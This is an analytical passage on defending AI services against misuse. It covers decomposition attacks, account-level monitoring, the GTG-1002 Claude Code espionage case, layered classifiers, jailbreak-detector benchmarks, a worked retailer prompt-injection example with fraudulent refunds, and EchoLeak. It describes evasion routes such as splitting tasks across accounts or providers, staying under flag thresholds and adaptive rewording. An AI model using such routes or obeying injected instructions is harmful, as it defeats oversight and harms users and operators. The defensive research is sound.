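Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tried to measure how much an attacker gains by splitting a harmful task into pieces. Their hypothetical attacker has a weak model on his own computer that refuses nothing and access to a strong model that refuses harmful requests. The weak model splits the task, the strong one answers the pieces, and the weak one combines the answers. They define *uplift* as the attacker's success rate with both models minus his success rate with the weak one alone.

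To measure uplift, the researchers needed questions that the weak model couldn't answer and that a well-guarded model would refuse. They generated 4,800 candidates and kept about 1 percent, including 50 multiple-choice questions in biology. GPT-5 answered 1 percent of these correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The best of four jailbreaks raised this to 19 percent, and decomposition raised it to 51 percent. Decomposition had no such advantage with less guarded models. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, jailbreaks reached 89 percent and decomposition reached 82 percent.

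Decomposition may therefore matter most for the models with the best filters and refusals, since attackers will turn to it when simpler methods fail. But the increase from 1 to 51 percent overstates what the attacker learned, because refusals score zero on a multiple-choice test, where guessing would get some answers right. The weak model alone scored about as well as guessing. Brown and colleagues also found a smaller uplift for questions about hacking than for questions about biology.

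They then tested how well a classifier could detect the pieces. Their measure, the *AUC*, is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A version of LlamaGuard scored 0.71 on jailbreak prompts and 0.60 on the pieces of split questions. After training on examples of exactly these attacks, it scored 0.89 and 0.76.

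For the account, a model judged together the 30 most suspicious prompts from each simulated user's history of up to 400. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained LlamaGuard as the judge, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, a much larger model. More history evidently helps little unless the model is good at relating the prompts to one another.

Brown and colleagues give no single false-positive rate, but they report that the rate rose significantly for every classifier when attackers mixed harmless questions into their history. A detector that flags a user for three odd questions among 400 will also flag many honest people who ask a lot of questions. But the harmless users in this test asked only about biology and hacking, so they were much harder to tell from attackers than a retailer's customers would be.

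### Counting what a user has collected

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared three ways of delivering the same split task: in one prompt, over several turns of a conversation, and in separate sessions with no shared history. They ran two tasks, a phishing kit and an incendiary device, 20 times each per delivery method on nine models. An attempt counted as a success if the results met at least half of a list of criteria. On average, 19 percent of attempts succeeded in one prompt, 26 percent over several turns and 37 percent in separate sessions. The models also refused less often when the pieces came separately. Splitting the task made no meaningful difference for two of the nine models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

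Their detector, Magnet, uses an expert's checklist of what each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model ticks the items the session produced, and the ticks stay on the user's record. Magnet flags the user when the record covers a set share of the requirements for any one attack. For the surprise party, the list would include a cake, balloons, chairs and the wife's timetable. A second cake or a hundred orders of printer paper wouldn't change the record, so an attacker can't hide the evidence among ordinary requests.

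Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors that used the same language model on 336 scenarios. One evaluated each session separately. The other picked the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and evaluated them together, much like Brown and colleagues' method.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 96 percent | 45 percent |
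| The 20 most suspicious messages | 95 percent | 72 percent |
| Magnet | About 95 percent (calculated from its other scores) | 75 percent |

Most of the improvement comes from looking at the account at all. The 3-point difference between Magnet and the simpler account-level detector is too small to mean much on 336 scenarios. Magnet did do better when an attacker repeated one session's messages 25 times to crowd out the rest, with a recall of 66 percent compared with 43 percent for the simpler detector.

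The first row gives some support to moderation, since nearly half of these attacks were visible in a single session even though their designers had split them up to avoid that. Magnet also uses only the model's answers, as output moderation does, but it catches more because it stores them.

The paper gives no false-positive rate. Isak and Dressman describe the set of scenarios as balanced, which suggests that half were harmful. If so, the rate is about 2 percent for the session detector and between 3 and 4 percent for Magnet. That would be far too high for a large service. With a million users, of whom 100 are attackers, Magnet would catch about 75 attackers and flag more than 35,000 other people. The real figure would probably be lower, because some of the "harmless" scenarios were failed attacks, which look unusually suspicious, and because an operator could require more ticks before acting.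 A flag from such a system would still justify only a closer look, not closing an account.

The checklist also works only for attacks that somebody has thought of in advance, and some harmful projects match very few of its items. Brown and colleagues cite the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. According to the press reports they quote, he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A complete record of those questions would look much like one from somebody who enjoys shooting and fireworks.

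### An espionage campaign made of routine tasks

All the evidence on accounts so far comes from simulated users. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known real case. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

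The group's software split each attack into technical tasks, such as checking whether a password worked, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate alone. The software kept track of the whole attack and combined the results across sessions, so Claude never had full information about the attack. The operators also said they worked for real security companies and were testing their clients' defences, the same kind of claim that Cisco Talos found in its logs.

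Anthropic says it detected the operation because the activity went on for so long. At its peak, the activity ran to thousands of requests, several per second, which is faster than any human could type. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it identified them and notified the victims where it thought this appropriate.

This supports the case for monitoring accounts about as directly as a single incident can. The individual pieces of the attack got past the model's training and whatever filters were in place, but monitoring detected the pattern they formed. The incident also shows a limit of monitoring, which detected the pattern only after the group had broken into some of its targets.

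But Anthropic wrote this account itself, and outsiders can't check much of it. The company doesn't disclose which signal led it to detect the campaign, how long the group had been active by then, how many accounts the group used or how many innocent customers the same signal flags in a normal month. Anthropic also sells the model and the safeguards, and its report ends by arguing for continuing to develop such models. A hacking campaign that sends several requests per second is also easy to notice. An attacker who asked one question a week would leave no such pattern, and we can't learn from a report on a detected campaign how many others the company missed.

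### What a wider view costs, and where it ends

People who prefer filters object that reading more costs more and intrudes on users' privacy, and that a determined attacker can avoid it anyway.

The argument about cost is now much weaker. The first exchange classifier needed a lot of extra computing, but Anthropic estimates that the final system would add only about 1 percent if applied to Claude Opus 4 traffic. Monitoring accounts need not take much more. The method that Brown and colleagues tested stores a few dozen prompts per user and calls one more model. Paying staff to investigate the flags is likely to cost more than the computing.

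Privacy is a more serious objection. Keeping a file on every user is more intrusive than reading one exchange and discarding it, and Pramod and colleagues themselves describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism. With a checklist like Magnet's, an operator could in principle store less text by keeping the ticks and deleting the conversations. But a user whose secret record listed "explosives chemistry" because they had helped a child with homework would have good reason to object, and nobody could check whether the tick was fair once the text was deleted.

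The third reply is the strongest. Every account-level test here assumed that all of an attacker's requests come from one account. Brown and colleagues respond that opening new accounts takes time and money, that providers could verify identities more strictly, and that constantly switching accounts may itself look suspicious. Isak and Dressman suggest linking accounts by payment method, device or internet address. These ideas are reasonable, but neither paper tests them. Linking accounts this way would also connect unrelated people, such as two students who share a university's internet address.

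Misuse is harder still to detect when it is spread across several providers. Anthropic could see only what GTG-1002 did with Claude. An attacker can send each piece of a task to whichever company's model is least likely to refuse it, and Isak and Dressman expect this to succeed more often than the attacks they tried. In the method Brown and colleagues studied, the weak model puts the pieces together on the attacker's own computer, where no provider sees the result.

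The filter would miss those pieces too. Even the widest view a single company can have is partial, so both sides need some answer for the attacks that get past them.

### A test that would settle it

Pramod and colleagues offer the cleanest comparison so far. Two of their monitors used the same model to judge the agent's action. The one that saw only the latest message caught 78 percent of split tasks, and the one that saw the whole conversation caught 94 percent. But their test did not go beyond a single conversation, and it allowed false alarms on up to 10 percent of harmless transcripts. Cunningham and colleagues changed both the size of the classifier and the amount of text. Isak and Dressman kept the model the same but published no false-positive rate. Brown and colleagues used the same trained LlamaGuard on single prompts and on accounts, and AUC was 3 points higher on accounts, but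 AUC averages over all thresholds and an operator has to choose one.

A better test would give one classifier the same attacks in four forms: single answers, exchanges, conversations and whole accounts. The harmless examples should come from real traffic. The attackers should know how the safeguard works and be free to open more accounts. The reported result should be the share of attacks stopped before the attacker gets anything useful, at a false-positive rate the operator could accept.

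The false-flag rate would have to be per user. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05 percent of exchanges and its errors are independent, a person with 1,000 exchanges has about a 39 percent chance of at least one false flag. Yet that classifier's reported rate looks much better than that of one that wrongly flags 1 percent of accounts. Studies that report one rate per exchange and the other per account can make either classifier look good.

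If reviewing single exchanges stopped nearly as many attacks in such a test as reviewing whole accounts, most operators would have little reason to keep histories for that kind of harm. The case for monitoring would be very strong, at least for harms as serious as weapons, if the share of attacks stopped rose sharply only when the whole account was reviewed. The result could easily differ between insults, which can be recognized from one sentence, and espionage. Only the large providers have enough traffic to run the test, and they would have to pool their records to study attacks spread over several companies.

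## Whether two layers catch more than one, and at what cost in false alarms

Nobody has run such a test, so operators have to rely on weaker evidence when deciding whether a second safeguard is worth adding. The usual argument for adding one is that failure rates multiply. In an idealised example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten, and all ten fail together only one time in ten billion. That figure assumes the failures are independent, and it leaves out false alarms, which increase with every layer that can block a request.

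### A million requests and one attacker

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, 100 of them attacks from a single account. The service's moderation filter misses 10 percent of the attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of legitimate requests. Its attack detector misses 20 percent and wrongly flags 0.5 percent.

The moderation filter alone lets 10 attacks through. If the two safeguards' misses are independent, the detector catches 8 of those 10, and 2 pass both. If the detector misses all 10, it adds only false alarms.

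| The service blocks a request if | Attacks that pass, independent misses | Attacks that pass, overlapping misses | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderation flags it | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| The detector flags it | 20 | 20 | 5,000 |
| Either one flags it | 2 | 10 | About 6,000 |
| Both flag it | 28 | 20 | About 5 |

The last column assumes that the false alarms are independent. Even if the misses are independent too, blocking on either flag refuses about 625 more legitimate requests for each extra attack it stops. That is worth accepting if the attackers want help with weapons, but not if they want mildly offensive text. *WAInjectBench* (2025), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, describes the same trade-off. Acting on any detector's flag catches more attacks but raises more false alarms, while requiring flags from several detectors reduces both.

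Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give a formula for the cases between full independence and full overlap:

```
share that pass both = p1 × p2 + r × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))
```

Here p1 and p2 are the two miss rates, and r is the correlation between the misses. With miss rates of 10 and 20 percent, the formula gives 2 percent plus r times 12 percent. The highest correlation these two rates allow is two-thirds, which gives the worst case of 10 missed attacks.

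### Why two safeguards miss the same attacks

Some attacks are hard for almost any classifier. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) reports that Prompt Guard 2, Meta's attack detector, missed 3 of 30 injected instructions about misinformation but 25 of 30 that involved translation, a difference that an overall miss rate would not show.

When the same attacks are hard for both safeguards, that alone can remove most of the benefit expected from multiplying their miss rates. Suppose that 20 of the 100 attacks use a disguise that both safeguards handle badly. Moderation misses 8 of these and the detector misses 16. Of the 80 plain attacks, moderation misses 2 and the detector misses 4. The overall miss rates are still 10 percent for moderation and 20 percent for the detector, and multiplying them would predict that 2 attacks pass both. But even if the misses are independent within each group, about 6 attacks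 pass both, nearly all of them disguised.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs written independently from one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. People with similar training make similar mistakes on the same hard parts of a problem. Nogueira and colleagues found much the same with code from twelve language models, where a majority vote of five programs gained less than half the reliability it would have gained if the programs had failed independently. Two detectors trained on the same public collections of jailbreaks could easily miss the same attacks.

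### What measurements of pairs have found

The clearest measurements are of agents' actions. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) assembled 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a safeguard should block. Yang checked them with 174 fixed rules, which look for patterns in the action's text, and with four language models acting as judges.

Two judges each missed 10.5 percent of the bad actions, and 5.2 percent got past both. If their errors had been independent, only 1.1 percent would have. The rules alone missed 13.4 percent, but only 1.3 percent got past both the rules and one of these judges, about what independence predicts. The typical correlation between misses was 0.43 for two judges and 0.01 for the rules and a judge, counting referral to a human as a miss. If those correlations held in the worked example, about 7 attacks would pass a pair of similar safeguards and about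 2 would pass a pair of different ones.

How accurate a safeguard was when used alone was a poor guide to how much it added to other safeguards. An extra pack of rules for cloud computing cut the rules' miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent, but it caught no additional bad actions when added to three judges. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86 percent of bad actions when used alone, but it caught a few that the judges had let through.

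Rules and judges may not be nearly independent in other settings. Some of Yang's test cases had been used to tune the rules. On 189 outside cases, the rules missed 53 percent of the bad actions, and the rule-judge pairs were about midway between full overlap and independence. Nobody in the test was trying to evade the rules either, and Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them.

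Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, an older open-weight model. They attacked each safeguard separately with the same 100 harmful requests and recorded which requests got through. Requests that got past one safeguard tended to get past the others. But the results of two runs of the same attack on the model with no safeguard also had a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards had a clearly higher one. This suggests that much of the overlap came from some requests being easier to get answered than others.

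This experiment doesn't directly show how many attacks would get past the combined safeguards, because the attacker used different wording against each one. Two safeguards may both be vulnerable to requests about explosives, yet each may catch the prompt that defeats the other. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore also tested the safeguards as a stack, which performed worse than the separate results had predicted. More attacks got through than predicted in every comparison precise enough to tell, and the stack refused 83 percent of harmless test prompts instead of the predicted 60 percent. These prompts resembled harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer refusals. The prediction error still matters, and it may have arisen because some safeguards alter the prompt before it reaches the next one.

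### Harmful subjects and suspicious wording

Moderation filters and attack detectors detect different things, so their misses might overlap less than those of two similar models. Ordinary tests can't easily show whether they do. If a test contains only harmful jailbreaks and plain harmless questions, a detector can score well just by recognising jailbreaks, regardless of subject.

BELLS, a benchmark that Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, introduced, varies the two separately. It has 990 plain prompts, divided into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 versions of them in jailbreak form. A prompt can therefore be a plain request for a bomb recipe or an elaborate jailbreak that asks for hot chocolate. The results for five of the systems were as follows, in percent:

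| System | Harmful jailbreaks caught | Plain harmful requests caught | Plain harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, asked if the prompt is harmful | 87 | 87 | 1.5 |
| NeMo | 80 | 86 | 19 |
| Lakera | 78 | 67 | 10 |
| Prompt Guard | 55 | 5 | 0.6 |
| LLM Guard | 80 | 0.2 | 0 |

(The published table has the first two columns under each other's headings, to judge by its breakdown of plain requests into categories.)

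LLM Guard caught most jailbreaks but almost none of the plain harmful requests. An operator that used it alone would block a request for a bomb recipe framed as a story but allow the same request asked directly. In a blog post on the results, also called *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the researchers add that such detectors flag anything in a jailbreak template, even a harmless request about hot chocolate. They are therefore useful alongside a moderation filter but a poor replacement for one.

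The benchmark's overall score partly hides this. Half of the score depends on not flagging plain harmless prompts, and harmless prompts in jailbreak form don't count toward it. A detector that never flagged anything would score 0.5, compared with 0.70 for LLM Guard.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a newer version, tested 33 systems, including current models. The best specialised moderation filters had caught up with general-purpose models, detecting 93 to 96 percent of harmful content, and were about five times as fast. Jailbreak detectors had not improved in the same way. Every dedicated one flagged, on average, more than 25 percent of harmless requests written in jailbreak form, and Lakera Guard flagged 82 percent of them while catching 95 percent of the harmful ones. Prompt-injection detectors did much better. PIGuard, for example, caught 92 percent of injections with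 a false-positive rate of 0.3 percent. No general-purpose model caught more than 69 percent, but Waibl and colleagues had asked those models to look for harm, not injection.

Most of the systems are also weak against jailbreaks that spell out a request in pictures made of keyboard characters. Seventeen of the 19 caught fewer than half of these attempts, and the other two also flagged most harmless pictures. An operator could combine several of these products and still be exposed to this technique.

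Fewer studies have tested combinations of general-purpose models. In the blog post, a vote among three of them had a detection rate of 94 percent, compared with 90 percent for the best single model. The test had only 100 prompts, so the difference could be chance. Mariaccia and colleagues also found that a model's answers often contradict its own judgement. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did this on about 30 percent of prompts, for example by answering a question that it classified as harmful when asked to judge it. A second check by the same model can therefore catch something the first response missed.

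Neither benchmark reports how often two systems miss the same prompt, and neither uses live traffic. They show that safeguards can have different specialities, which is a reason to expect some benefit from combining them, but they don't measure that benefit.

### Counting flags by account

The detector in the worked example looks much more useful if the service counts flags instead of blocking each flagged request. A legitimate user who sends 20 requests a day can expect 0.1 false flags. If false flags are independent, the chance of five or more in a day is about 1 in 22 million. With 50,000 such users, a rule that suspends an account at its fifth flag in a day would suspend a legitimate user about once in 14 months. The attacker, whose attempts trigger the detector 80 percent of the time, reaches five flags after about six attempts and is suspended before making the other 94.

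Counting the detector's flags to suspend accounts works even if the two safeguards miss exactly the same attacks. In that case, blocking on the flags stops no additional attacks, because moderation has already blocked every attack the detector can recognise. But counting the flags still identifies the account, and on average about 0.6 attacks succeed before the suspension instead of 10.

The moderation filter's flags would work slightly better in this example, since the filter catches more attacks than the detector and makes fewer mistakes. The detector is needed when a user attempts jailbreaks that the model declines, as with the forged receipt, and the filter finds nothing harmful to count.

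The weakest assumption is that false flags fall evenly on everyone. A novelist who writes dialogue for a poisoner, or a security researcher who tests prompts for a living, will trigger the detector repeatedly. Suppose that 2 percent of users are like this and that the detector flags a tenth of their requests, while everyone else's rate is low enough to keep the average at 0.5 percent. About 43 innocent people would then reach five flags every day, although the detector's published false-positive rate would be the same as if the flags fell evenly.

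An attacker can also stay under the daily limit of five flags by spreading attempts across accounts or days. For example, 25 accounts could make four attempts each, or a single account could make one attempt a day. The service could count flags over a week instead, but then about 37 innocent users would reach five flags each week, even if errors were evenly spread.

An attacker can also succeed before the account is suspended. If moderation blocks requests and the detector only counts them, the attacker has about a 42 percent chance of at least one success before the fifth flag, assuming independent misses. If the detector also blocks requests, the chance falls to about 12 percent. An operator might accept the higher figure for forged receipts, which it can cancel later, but it shouldn't accept either figure for instructions that could kill thousands of people, because the attacker still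 has them after the account is suspended.

### Attackers who learn from refusals

Most of this arithmetic treats the miss rate as fixed, but an adaptive attacker raises it by reusing whatever wording works. If each new wording has a 10 percent chance of passing moderation, he needs about 10 attempts for his first success, or about 50 if he also has to pass an independent detector. After that, nearly all of his attacks may pass until somebody notices.

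Real attackers don't choose wordings at random, so the added work can be as small as the extra round or two in Xin and colleagues' test. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that how strong a safeguard seemed depended heavily on the method of attack. Their best safeguard, a classifier with 8 billion parameters, cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74 to 3 percent. A different attack succeeded 19 percent of the time against the same classifier, with about a thirtieth of the effort.

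They also tested an activation probe, the kind of classifier that does the first screening in Constitutional Classifiers++. It distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.93, but it blocked none of the prompts from an attacker who knew about it, because the attack moved the probe's scores into the range of harmless prompts. Their probe was a basic one with no larger classifier behind it, so the result doesn't carry over to Anthropic's system. It does show that a good score on fixed examples is weak evidence of how a classifier will perform against an attacker who can adjust.

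A refusal also shows the attacker which wordings to abandon. This is a reason to respond to weak signals by silently adding to a score instead, because an attacker who can't tell he has been flagged has nothing to adjust to until the account closes. Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, conclude that defenders should monitor requests in batches as well as individually, because the paper's automated attack on deployed classifiers is hard to stop in any one exchange but triggers many flags as it runs.

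Opening new accounts weakens this defence but doesn't make it worthless. On the figures above, an attacker who faces two independent blocking layers and a limit of five flags would use up eight or nine accounts to succeed once. If only moderation blocks and the detector just counts flags, he would need two or three. How much that deters him depends on what an account costs.

### What Vassilev's proof establishes

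Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, argues that no arrangement of layers can be perfect. His paper appeared in a peer-reviewed journal in May 2026, and in June NIST announced it as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, starts with an operator's policy and the set of prompts it forbids. The set is infinite because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. He models every guardrail as a *checker*, a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and accepts only if the proof is valid. He then adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which holds that a finite set of mathematical rules can't prove every mathematical truth.

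He uses the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n* bits". Only a finite number of programs have *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and print the first *x* for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. For large *n*, this program can be shorter than *n* bits, because writing down *n* takes few bits (20 if *n* is a million) and the rest of the program has a fixed length. If it ever printed a prompt, it would have done what a valid proof shows no program that short can do. So it never prints anything, and the checker can't prove the statement for any prompt, even though it is true of infinitely many.

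Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. This goes well beyond the unprovable statement, which concerns the length of the program needed to print a prompt. A filter can block a prompt without settling that question. A filter that refuses everything has no bypass, so the conclusion also requires assuming that the system remains useful. The search goes through "every forbidden prompt", which requires some way of recognising them that an operator could use as a filter.

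The first version of the proof assumes prompts of any length and unlimited computing power. A second version covers real systems, which limit prompt length. With that limit, a complete list of forbidden prompts exists in principle, but Vassilev points out that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every possible text.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a related result about programs. If the danger lies in what a program does, no guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some safe ones. The operator must therefore choose between misses and false alarms, as in the worked example.

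Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, illustrates the difficulty with a program that searches for a counterexample to an unsolved mathematical conjecture and does something forbidden only if it finds one. Nobody can currently certify that this program is safe. With a time limit, every program becomes checkable, but a checker that is always right must take nearly the whole limit on some of them. Pérez-Acle stresses that these are worst cases, which random programs rarely trigger, and that they don't show how likely harm is. A gatekeeper can also avoid the problem by admitting only programs from a checkable list that includes everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse. The retailer similarly pays refunds only for orders that the warehouse has logged as returned.

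None of these proofs measures how much effort an attacker needs. A proof that a bypass exists applies equally to a system that fails on one attempt in 50 and to one that fails on one in 50 million. Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding a bypass. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the UK AI Security Institute had broken every system it tested, but that for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. That increase helps defenders a great deal, but the proofs don't reflect it.

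NIST concludes that operators should keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails as they find them, and limit the damage from those that succeed. The goal is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. This conclusion doesn't depend on the details of the proof.

### Which flags should block, and which should count

In the worked example, if errors are independent, both safeguards flag 72 attacks and about 5 legitimate requests. A request with both flags is therefore an attack about 94 percent of the time, which is a good reason to block it. A request that only the detector flags is an attack about once in 625 times, so it makes more sense to let it through and add a point to the account's score.

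*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) makes a similar distinction between ranking prompts by risk and deciding whether to allow them. A detector may rank attacks above most harmless prompts and still refuse too many legitimate ones at any threshold that catches the attacks. Such a detector belongs in a score. On the evidence so far, a reasonable division would be:

| Signal | Response |
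|---|---|
| Severe harmful content in the prompt or answer | Block |
| A tool call that breaks a fixed rule, such as a refund without a return | Block |
| Flags from both moderation and the attack detector | Block |
| A likely injected instruction before an action that is hard to reverse | Hold for approval |
| Jailbreak wording around a harmless request | Add to the score |
| A reworded version of a refused request | Add to the score |

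The hot chocolate jailbreak explains the fifth row. The request is harmless, but its sender may be testing whether the jailbreak works before asking for something harmful. For injected instructions, the score should be assigned to the sender of the document, not the user.

Holding requests for approval also makes products harder to compare. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 bad actions to a human. Five of the study's conclusions reversed depending on whether those actions were counted as caught or missed, so an operator with no reviewers could buy the wrong product by relying on such figures.

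Which signals block a request and which only add to a score should also depend on the stakes. If a single successful attack would be catastrophic, the service has to block on weaker signals and accept the false alarms that result. Even a fairly accurate detector may belong in the score, rather than blocking by itself, if the worst outcome is an embarrassing screenshot.

An operator can test whether a layer is worth having by running it on live traffic for a few weeks without letting it block anything. The most informative result is the number of attacks that only this layer caught. But in the worked example, reviewers would have to find 8 attacks among about 5,000 flags a day, and a sample of 500 flags would contain fewer than one attack on average. The operator should therefore also send its own set of known attacks, including disguised ones, through the live system and record which layers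 miss each one.

The operator should count false alarms by task as well as by person. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compares detectors of injected instructions partly by the share of tasks with at least one flag on harmless tool output, since one wrong block can stop a whole task. The operator should also measure refusals with all the layers running, because Alotaibi and Ahmed's sums were too low. For the score, the useful figures are how many innocent accounts reach the limit each week, and how many attempts and accounts a tester who knows about the safeguards needs to succeed once.

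If weeks of such counts show no attack that only the detector caught, the service should stop blocking the requests the detector flags, which would let through about 5,000 more legitimate requests a day. It can keep counting the flags as long as they identify accounts that moderation alone would have missed.

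## Cases in which moderation hid an unrepaired weakness

An operator that counts blocks and flags learns only about the attacks its safeguards recognise. If the damage comes from attacks they miss, the counts can improve while the losses continue. This could easily happen to the retailer's support team.

### A dashboard that improves while money disappears

Suppose the assistant also drafts replies to support emails, and staff skim the drafts and send them. (The figures here are invented.) The output filter normally blocks about 30 drafts a week. One week in May it blocks 90, and the next week it blocks 210, nearly all for insults. Milder insults get past the filter, and busy staff send some of them. Complaints about rude replies rise from 2 a week to 25.

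The team lowers the filter's threshold for hateful content from medium to low, so the filter now blocks mild insults too. Complaints fall back to 3 a week. The dashboard shows many blocks and few complaints, and the team closes the case.

But the model wrote the insults because it followed instructions in emails from strangers, and the same kind of email can get it to pay a refund. Someone testing whether an assistant follows hidden text might well start with an insult, which takes little effort and shows up in the reply. The stricter filter removes the insult but has no effect on the refund, which never passes through it. Nobody complains about the refund either, because the attacker wanted it and the employee sees a courteous draft.

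The filter still helped, because customers no longer receive insults. But the team was wrong to judge the whole assistant by complaints about its wording. A weekly count of refunds without a logged return would have exposed the problem much sooner.

### Tracing the blocks to their cause

The team should start by grouping the blocked drafts, and grouping them by source document gives a better lead than grouping them by employee. Three employees account for 170 of the 210 blocks in the second week, but the rota shows that they handle most of the morning's email. Of the 210 blocks, 195 followed emails from eleven addresses, and all of those emails contain the same hidden paragraph. The retailer can group drafts by source only if it logs which emails the model had read before it wrote each draft.

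Next, the team reproduces the fault in a test environment with the filter off, while the live filter stays on. The test environment has the same model, system prompt and tools as the live assistant, but the customers are invented, the payment system is a dummy, and nothing connects to the outside world. If the test filter were on, a tester would often see only an error message and couldn't tell whether the model had obeyed the email or quoted an angry customer. With it off, the tester can read what the model wrote and compare it with the commands it sent.

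The operator can't always switch the filter off. Microsoft requires approval, so the retailer may have to apply first. In the meantime, it can use the most lenient setting available and judge each run by its tool calls. Testing a different model that has no filter would prove little, because models differ so much in how readily they follow injected text. The team should also switch off its attack detector, because otherwise the test may show only that the detector recognises this particular paragraph.

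A single run can miss the fault, because a model can respond differently to the same email each time. If the fault occurs in 5 percent of runs, a tester who tries 20 times has a 36 percent chance of never seeing it. With 60 tries, the chance falls to about 5 percent.

The team writes a test email that contains the hidden paragraph and an order to refund an invented purchase. It also builds two repairs. One is a *separate reader*, a copy of the model without tools that reads the email and passes on only the order number and a type of request from a fixed list. The other is a payment rule, which limits refunds to orders that the warehouse has logged as returned. The team then runs the email 100 times on each version of the assistant:

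| Version of the assistant | Abusive drafts that reach staff | Refund commands | Refunds paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, filter on | 1 | 24 | 24 |
| Original, filter off | 62 | 25 | 25 |
| Original, filter off, no hidden text in the email | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Separate reader only, filter off | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Payment rule only, filter off | 60 | 23 | 0 |
| Both repairs, filter off | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Both repairs, filter on | 0 | 8 | 0 |

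The filter stopped nearly all the insults but made no real difference to the refunds. Both problems disappeared when the team removed the hidden text from the email, so the cause was untrusted text rather than, for example, a badly written system prompt.

The separate reader stops the insults because an insult isn't on its list. It doesn't stop every refund, because it can correctly classify the email as a refund request, and the assistant may then act on it. The payment rule prevents the loss by removing the assistant's excess authority, but the model still follows strangers' instructions and insults people when the filter is off, so the retailer needs both repairs.

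Some of the zeros in the table are more reliable than others. If a model obeys a hidden paragraph in 3 percent of runs, a tester will see no failures in 100 runs about one time in 20. The payment rule is ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same order record, so the team can test it with a few well-chosen cases, such as a returned parcel that already has a refund.

The team keeps the email as a *regression test*, which checks that the old fault hasn't returned. It adds several rewordings, one in Polish, and runs the whole set whenever the retailer or its supplier changes the model, the system prompt or the tools. The test should fail if the dummy payment system pays a refund without a return. With the filter on, the original assistant would have passed 99 times out of 100 if the test had only checked the drafts for rude words.

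The final test has the filter on because the live assistant will run that way, and only a test of the complete system can show problems in how the filter interacts with the rest of the application. For example, the filter might block a draft after the assistant has already paid a refund. The employee would see an error and ask for another draft, and the assistant might pay the refund again.

Once the repairs work, the team can compare past refunds with the warehouse's records to find out how much the retailer lost. It can probably also return the threshold to medium, so that the filter blocks fewer legitimate replies.

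### Why public cases are less clear

No well-documented public case follows this pattern exactly. None of the records discussed below shows that moderation was the only safeguard, and some contain no mention of a moderation filter. The pattern may be rare. It may also be rarely reported, because a team whose filter hides a fault doesn't know about the fault, and a company that finds out has little reason to announce it.

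The public cases are better evidence on a narrower point, which is how much of an attack a perfect moderation filter could have recognised.

### EchoLeak and its successors in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions using the emails and files that the employee can open. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported to Microsoft that an outsider could extract confidential data from it by sending the employee one email. The employee didn't have to click anything. The attack worked when the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak, and it is listed in the public catalogue of security flaws as CVE-2025-32711.

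*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes three safeguards that the attack got past. An attack detector checked incoming text for injected instructions, but the email was worded as an ordinary business request to its human recipient. A second safeguard removed external links from Copilot's answers but recognised only some of the ways to write a link. The third, a *content security policy*, listed the sites from which a browser may load things such as images. The list included a Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses on request, so the data could leave through it.

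All three are security checks that don't judge whether content is harmful. A moderation filter would have had little to flag, because the email was businesslike, the answer dealt with the employee's question, and the leak looked to him like a broken image.

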